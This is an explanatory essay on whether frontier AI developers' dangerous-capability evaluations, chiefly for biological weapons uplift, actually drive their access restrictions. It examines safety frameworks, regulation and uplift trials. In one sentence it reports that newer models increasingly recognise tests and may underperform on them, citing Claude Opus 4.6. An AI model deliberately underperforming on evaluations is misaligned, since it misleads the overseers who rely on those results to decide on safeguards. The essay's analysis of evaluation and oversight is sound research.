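# Do internal dangerous-capability evaluations drive frontier AI developers' restrictions on access?

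## Background: evaluations, access restrictions and what "drive" could mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm if the model's safeguards were absent or failed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these tests before releasing a new model, mainly to check whether it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also limit what people can do with their models. The models refuse some requests, filters block others, and a few models are available only to selected customers or only inside the company. Developers often cite their test results to explain the more serious restrictions. That explanation may well be true, but a company can also hold a model back because it is short of computing power or because a government asked it to, and in either case it could cite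 a worrying test result as a respectable public reason.

### Why developers test, and why they test for biology

Developers test models after training because they cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. A language model learns from a vast number of books, papers and online discussions, and it acquires skills that nobody at the company individually chose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training. Testing also saves money. Strong safeguards are expensive, and the scheme in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) aims to require them only for models that pose the risk in question.

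Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for concern about biology in particular. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. The materials and equipment have also become cheaper and easier to get, so a larger part of what still stops an attacker is a lack of know-how, which a language model can supply. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Whether such a score brings anyone closer to a working weapon is disputed, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, itself describes the risk as low-probability and high-impact.

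Anthropic also observed that, as of July 2025, every frontier developer's safety framework (its published policy on evaluations and safeguards) made some reference to biological risk. This is nearly right. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve frameworks, eleven of which list biological weapons as a threat, either alone or within the wider class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The exception is the framework of the Canadian company Cohere, which instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

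The testers want to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources already give. A model that recites a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic measured uplift in trials that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. If the internet-only group averaged 30 points out of 100 and the group with Claude averaged 50 (the figures are invented), the uplift on that task would be 20 points.

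The choice of baseline matters a good deal. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry's own consortium, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline moves, each new model can look harmless compared with the last one even as the absolute level of help keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated.

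A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's policy, that calls for stronger safeguards. The forum found that its members had converged on roughly the same threshold for biology. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. A model that only explains what a virus is falls below the threshold, while one that could reliably coach a beginner through the whole undertaking is above it. The forum concedes that nobody has defined "significantly", so developers have to use their own judgement about models between these two.

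### From refusal to withholding

The mildest restriction is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Every user gets the same model, the dangerous knowledge is still in it, and people keep finding wordings that get past the training.

A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's classifiers work in real time and target a narrow class of harmful information, so a biology student asking ordinary questions should, in principle, never notice them. As of September 2025, the company applied them only to the Claude Opus 4 family.

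Fallback means that the developer sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. It is stricter than a plain block because a developer can apply it to a whole field, and everyone who works in that field then loses the stronger model for that work. It can still feel gentler to users, because they get an answer. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed this kind of downgrading among the stopgaps for a model whose full safeguards were not ready.

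Under trusted access, the developer screens users rather than individual requests. Vetted users get capabilities that everyone else is denied, even for harmless purposes. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, a system that designs proteins, to selected researchers.

The strictest measure is to withhold the model. Meta's framework prescribed this for models at its "high" risk level unless mitigations brought the risk down. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers might still deploy certain dangerous systems, but only inside the company.

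Developers can combine these measures, and a public model may well have refusal training, classifiers and fallback together. But nearly all of them depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it at home or on a rented server, where there is no classifier unless they install one, no weaker model to fall back on and nobody to check credentials. Refusal training is preserved in the weights, but whoever downloads them can train it away. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it has to act before release, either by withholding the weights or by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, which is why most safety frameworks combine access rules with rules on information security.

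### Trigger, input or justification

The claim that evaluations "drive" restrictions could mean different things. On the most demanding reading, the result triggers the restriction under a rule the developer set in advance, so the only decision left after the evaluation is whether the model has crossed the threshold. In the Carnegie Endowment's scheme, a company names a "tripwire capability" and commits itself to particular safeguards if a model turns out to have it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices to create and deploy biological weapons.

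If test results trigger restrictions, an outsider should be able to find a policy, dated before the test, that specifies both the capability and the response. The restriction should begin with the first model that crosses the threshold, not with its weaker predecessors. It should apply only to uses related to what was tested, and the developer should impose it even when it reduces sales. Releasing a model that crossed the threshold without restrictions would count heavily against the trigger reading. So would changing the threshold shortly before a release.

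In 2025 several developers added safeguards to models, including Claude Opus 4, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A rule to restrict access unless tests show that the model is safe is still a rule set in advance, but applying it requires somebody to judge how much doubt is enough to justify restrictions.

On a weaker reading, the result is one input to a judgement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar approach, in which developers use the shared threshold mainly to inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards, and base their conclusions on several evaluations because a single one is unlikely to be conclusive. An outsider would expect restrictions to follow results only loosely on this reading. Two developers with similar scores might reasonably make different decisions, and their published reasoning should show them weighing mixed evidence.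 Other priorities would also sometimes override an accurate result, a case that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes in its analysis of how safety measures fail.

The input reading is very hard to refute because almost any pattern of decisions is compatible with a company having "taken the results into account". To make it a substantive claim, one needs a case in which the result changed and the decision changed with it.

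Finally, the developer may use the result only to justify a decision it made for other reasons. In that case, we should expect the developer to have planned the restriction before the tests were finished. It may also have released earlier models with similar scores without restrictions. We should also expect it to loosen the restriction when new computing capacity arrives or a rival releases something comparable, without any new test to explain the change. A developer can also use reassuring results to defend a release that management had already scheduled. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

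Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* traces how the field came to draw a similar distinction between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of findings. According to a 2021 study of vaccine modelling, *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used, or not, by global health organisations?*, use is instrumental when a decision can be traced to a specific piece of research, and symbolic when people cite research to support a stance. A trigger is the clearest case of instrumental use, an input is a weaker case, and justification is symbolic use. Conceptual use, in which findings slowly change how people think, does not fit neatly into any of the three readings. It may still matter, since years of biological test results could have shaped the policies that now contain the triggers.

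The readings of "drive" differ on whether the developer would have imposed the restriction if the test had come out differently. Newson, King and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Looking both ways*, their review of 144 studies of how health research affects policy, because there is no control case in which the research did not exist. Some of the studies started from a piece of research and looked for its effects, but had difficulty attributing any change to it because so much else was going on. Others worked backwards from a policy, which gave a fuller picture of the influences but could not always isolate the effect of one piece of research. Newson and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. For AI releases, that means looking at what followed an alarming result and also listing everything that might have caused a restriction. The nearest thing to a control group is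 a model of similar ability that its developer left unrestricted.

Even a good comparison will not settle every case, because a rule may trigger a restriction that the sales department wanted anyway. Either reason would then have been enough on its own.

### One company in three roles

All of this depends on outsiders being able to see the rules, the results and the dates, but they mostly see what the developer chooses to publish. The developer runs the test, makes the decision and writes the public account of both, usually in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, quotes Amazon's framework, under which the team that runs the evaluations reports any crossed threshold to senior leaders, who also approve the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision".

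Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in companies testing their own models, because the people who judge whether a model is too risky to release also want to release it quickly. They add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Some secrecy is justified, since developers leave out details of weapons scenarios that could help an attacker. But readers of a system card can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

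A developer's own statement of its motive deserves only modest weight, because a company would like to cite safety whether or not safety was the reason. Evidence deserves more weight if the developer fixed it before restricting access, as with a dated policy, or if it is outside the developer's control, as with a rival's conduct or a government laboratory's test.

Government laboratories test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Even a perfect outside test would show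 only that the result was correct, not that it influenced anyone's decisions. Showing influence would require internal records and interviews with staff, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both.

In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The underlying accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and monitoring model safety does not require the auditor to examine why a company restricted access to a model.

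## What the developers' written policies require

For a test result to trigger a restriction, someone has to judge the result, and a rule set in advance has to specify what happens next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the natural place to look for such a rule. The company has published every version since September 2023, so anyone can compare the wording in force on a given day with what the company did. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the policy's best-known commitment, to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

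### Anthropic's rules in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully tested. A model met this standard if its effective compute (a measure of training computation that accounts for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Staff ran the full tests on a version without safety training, because they had to assume that an attacker could steal the weights or use prompts to get around the model's refusals.

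The biological threshold, then called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would treat a model as over the threshold and apply ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, unless staff could show that the model probably lacked this ability. It first applied ASL-3 on this basis in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

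The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, judged the evidence. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, but neither body had to approve it.

Once a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help from it. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the same two people could approve stopgaps that gave equal assurance, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model in one field. They would choose the stopgap that disrupted customers least among those that were equally safe. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one. It would also pause training any comparable model until its protections against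 weight theft met the standard.

This is close to a trigger, but the company kept several ways to avoid it. The chief executive or the officer settled any ambiguity in the wording, and the board could amend the policy if they proposed it. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

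Anthropic had already used its power to amend the policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days late, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and in one domain did not design the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses did little harm, which is plausible. But the October 2024 version then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer, on the grounds that the science could not yet support one. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company made a good enough argument than whether it ran a particular test.

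Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a capability under assessment, for which the company would consider tiered access, but set no threshold for them. The tables in the 2026 versions have no cyber threshold either. So when Anthropic restricts a model because it is good at hacking, it may well be responding to a test, but it is not applying a capability threshold from this policy.

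### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general duty to pause. Its table of thresholds separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to meet the industry-wide standards but says it "cannot commit" to following them alone.

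Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the US government's slow progress on safety and to the risk that one company might be unable to build the protections that much stronger models would need. But Anthropic, which had done the most to popularise "if-then" commitments, also admitted that its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected and that it often could not tell whether a model had reached them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

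For biology, though, the rewrite loosened little in the short run. Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons (the threshold it now calls CB-1). Those protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and exemptions for trusted users. Because they were already in place, introducing them no longer depends on the evaluation result for each new model in the same class.

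The next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic later had to judge its Mythos 5 model against it. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Under the February 2026 wording, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the new wording. The threshold is now harder to reach in that the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, but easier in that the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic announced the revision, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among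 the policy changes. Anyone comparing two CB-2 judgements still has to check which wording each one used.

Version 3.0 introduced risk reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining danger, and assesses whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. If their case relies heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that Anthropic adds little to a danger that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. Version 3.0 is stricter than its predecessor in this respect.

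Outside review is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. "Highly capable" refers to automating AI research, so a model can cross either weapons threshold without triggering a required outside review. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand a review on its own initiative.

The provisions on competitors use the same definition. Anthropic must delay development and release if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. If all the rivals with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must also delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither duty applies if a careless rival has equally capable models. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard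 that would cost about the same, though this does not necessarily mean delaying development or release in the meantime.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. A company is always free to pause, so this adds no obligation.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of the policy opened by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. People wanted such a promise mainly for situations where keeping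 it is hard, so it fails if the company can drop it because rivals would otherwise get ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, replied to this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the change. He expected people to be upset, and accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. But the company had always been able to revise the policy, and the text had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky also defended flexibility itself, because AI changes quickly and a rigid rule can commit a company to measures that no longer make anyone safer and that take staff away from better ones. On this view, changing a good policy for a bad reason should be hard, but not every policy change should be.

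Karnofsky is right about the text, since version 2.2 contains both the footnote and the amendment procedure. But the footnote was narrower than the change that followed. It applied when a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by describing a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, and added that this situation had "not yet arisen". It used its general power to amend the policy to give up the commitment before that happened. This broke no rule, but people who had relied on Anthropic's promise have a fair complaint and good reason to give less weight to its next one.

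Flexibility also makes release decisions harder to explain. When a company can freely revise its rules for good reasons, outsiders have more trouble noticing when it revises them for bad ones.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still ties restrictions to capability levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model has Critical capability if it could create new routes to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, even during development, when no customer has access.

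The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. As at Anthropic, the people responsible for the company's commercial success make the final decision below board level. People can also disagree about what a clear rule requires, as they later did over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

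OpenAI's framework also says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Under this clause, OpenAI could loosen a restriction after a competitor's release without any new test of its own model.

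Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. Because a model might reach such a level between two rounds of testing, the company sets a lower alert threshold on its early-warning evaluations. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches the alert threshold, the company makes a response plan, which can include further assessment and safeguards. Reaching the threshold does not automatically lead to a restriction. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

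Readers of a Google DeepMind model report need to know which threshold a model has reached. "Alert threshold reached" means that the company can no longer be comfortable about the next few months, but it can still release the model as usual. Google DeepMind also treats some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society much less if only one company adopted them. Anthropic made the same argument five months later to justify rewriting its own policy.

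The framework that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published in August 2025 contains the most precise number. The company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological or chemical weapons. This is easy to check, but it measures how reliably the model refuses. A weak model with poor refusal training would fail, while a model with expert knowledge of virology would pass if it refused often enough. A failing result can delay a release until the refusals improve, but it doesn't show whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

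The limit is also looser than it sounds. If a model answers exactly 5% of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to refuse the same request repeatedly, but a determined attacker also varies the wording and learns from failures.

In the same framework, xAI reserves the right to conclude that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Its example is a model that creates a high risk of malicious hacking but helps defenders more than attackers. Weighing benefits against risks is sensible, but a company with such a clause can release a model after either a good or a bad score, so an outsider cannot predict the company's decision from the score.

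### Grades and legal duties

The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one by then. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored about 52%.

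The study graded documents, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company does 35% of what safety requires. A company could score better or worse than its conduct deserves, depending on how well it wrote its policy. The gaps in the policies matter more here than the scores. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capability at which they would stop development. Without a stated tolerance, a company can describe nearly any remaining risk as acceptable after seeing the results. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which moved further from fixed stopping points.

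California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires some of these documents. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

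Developers largely decide what their frameworks contain. SB 53 requires each company to describe its thresholds and mitigations but does not set the score at which a company must restrict a model. A company can also amend its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer's best-known policy may also not be the legally binding one. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaching one does not automatically breach the other.

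The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for providers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act, which legally requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signatories commit to defining risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk in advance, giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches of the Act since August 2026. The code comes closer than SB 53 to an enforceable trigger because it requires a developer to hold back a model that fails the developer's own criteria, although the developer writes those criteria and is the first to judge whether a model meets them.

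### What a rule can show about a decision

A written rule is most informative when it leaves a company little room to choose. For biology, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's High threshold both fixed the capability and the response in advance, so an outsider can check them against what the company then did. But an outsider cannot learn from a rule why a company decided a close case the way it did, and most of the important judgements at Anthropic and OpenAI have been close.

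Developers can also restrict access when no rule requires it. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. METR, an outside reviewer, had already suggested that Anthropic might be further along than it thought. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

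*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

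Under version 3.4, meeting the research threshold commits Anthropic to better security, fuller internal logs and published risk reports. It does not by itself require a pause, which is compulsory only in the two situations involving competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, called Anthropic's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

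## How far biological evaluations can settle a release decision

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make and release a biological weapon, because the test would involve making one. Every biological evaluation therefore measures a substitute. Developers use automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic used all three on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. These methods can give quite different impressions of the same model, and the most realistic ones take longest to run.

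### Automated tests

The simplest automated test is an exam. The model answers a hundred or more questions, a program marks the answers, and the developer compares the score with human experts' scores. A widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and they often require practical knowledge that people gain by working in a lab. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, partly because the recommended format gives credit only for selecting every true statement in a list and no false ones.

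Other tests give the model software tools and a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. When the researchers ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence, so at least some of this ability carries over to physical work.

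These tests leave out the person using the model. A model may answer an expert's question perfectly, but a beginner may not know to ask it, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The tests also leave out most of the physical work, including getting the materials.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers. Exam-style benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, two were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Models could still score higher on the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, but they already outscored the experts who took it.

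Benchmarks outside biology also saturate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding by Akhtar and colleagues that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation. The paper also offers a partial remedy, which is to use the transcripts of correct answers, since these still contain information about ability when the scores no longer do. This could help a developer rank its models, but it would not show how dangerous the most capable one is.

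Biological evaluation scores become hard to use in a release decision well before a model reaches full marks. Epoch AI points out that a poor score is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is very hard to interpret. A model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to coach anyone through making a virus, while one that answers them better than virologists might be able to, or might only be good at answering test questions. Anthropic had run into this problem by the time it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

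By late 2026 even freely downloadable models had reached this point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on a SecureBio test about human pathogens, on which a score of 31% beats the median expert. All 13 scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%. Beam, Reflection's own model, ranked first on this test but eleventh on one about designing DNA fragments. A developer could make its model look much weaker or stronger by choosing which test to emphasise.

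Outsiders also know little about how developers run the tests they design themselves. Epoch AI cites the Claude Opus 4 system card, where Anthropic set one threshold for concern at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic had not published the score range or the marking scheme. A marking scheme might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the score range could. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk.

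### Red-teaming by experts

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, often playing an attacker, and judge how useful its advice would be. They can catch things that no answer key covers, such as a plan that looks sound but would fail at one step. They can also follow up on interesting answers, which a fixed set of exam questions doesn't allow.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, value red-teaming for showing that a dangerous ability exists, but doubt that it can establish whether non-experts in general would benefit. There is usually no comparison group doing the same work without the model, so nobody knows how far the specialists doing the testing would have got without it. A specialist's well-chosen question can also give away part of the answer. The result is a professional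 opinion, so it depends on which specialists the developer hired and how many.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

An uplift trial compares people working with the model to people working without it, ideally assigned at random. In many trials, including Anthropic's two-day planning exercise, participants write a plan, so the results don't show whether they could have carried it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The tasks modelled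 the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy as a stand-in. To succeed, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus, each to a fixed standard. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters for predictions (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

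The models did seem to help a little with the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group succeeded. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model raises success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce success, to 2.62.

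Models that beat experts on exams were of little use to novices, but Hong and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the models' limits and how much to the users'. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, so they may have missed help that was available.

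The results are different for tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A reassuring result for novices therefore can't be assumed to hold for a capable biology graduate who wants to cause harm.

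The laboratory trial was also too slow to inform any one release. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the trial needed four people's attention for over a year and cost $1.9 million. The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year, using them to check what the quick tests mean, and building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. This is sensible for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can tighten access later, but it works much less well for an open-weight model, which cannot be recalled after release.

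CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, concerns help given to experts, and trials with experts are harder to organise. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), only Anthropic runs these trials, there is no standard design and outsiders cannot replicate them. Newer models also increasingly recognise tests and may underperform on them. Claude Opus 4.6 gave less help than expected, possibly for this reason rather than because it was less capable.

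### When a trial cannot decide

Suppose ten people attempt a task with a model and ten attempt it without one. Six succeed with the model and three without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, which sounds alarming.

Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues also used, measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least this uneven. If the model made no difference, the same nine people would have succeeded in either group. There are 167,960 equally likely ways for nine successes to fall among twenty people, and in 31,060 of them at least six land in the model group, a probability of about 0.185. Counting results equally lopsided in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.37. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they claim an effect.

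So the trial has not established uplift, but it is far from ruling it out. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.7 to 5.9, so the model might reduce people's chances of success by about a third or raise them almost sixfold. If the model doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about one time in eight. The developer would need nearly fifty people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect.

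If a trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out, two companies can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence because they place the burden of proof differently. A company that restricts a model only if a trial shows uplift will release it freely, while one that releases a model freely only if a trial rules uplift out will restrict it. The more permissive rule also gives a company an incentive to keep its trials small, since small trials rarely detect uplift.

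Instead of using significance tests, a company could weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit. This is probably the better approach, because a modest chance of helping to cause a pandemic matters more than a modest chance of delaying a biologist's work by a few hours. But the company would have to decide how much risk to accept, and hardly any safety framework gives a figure.

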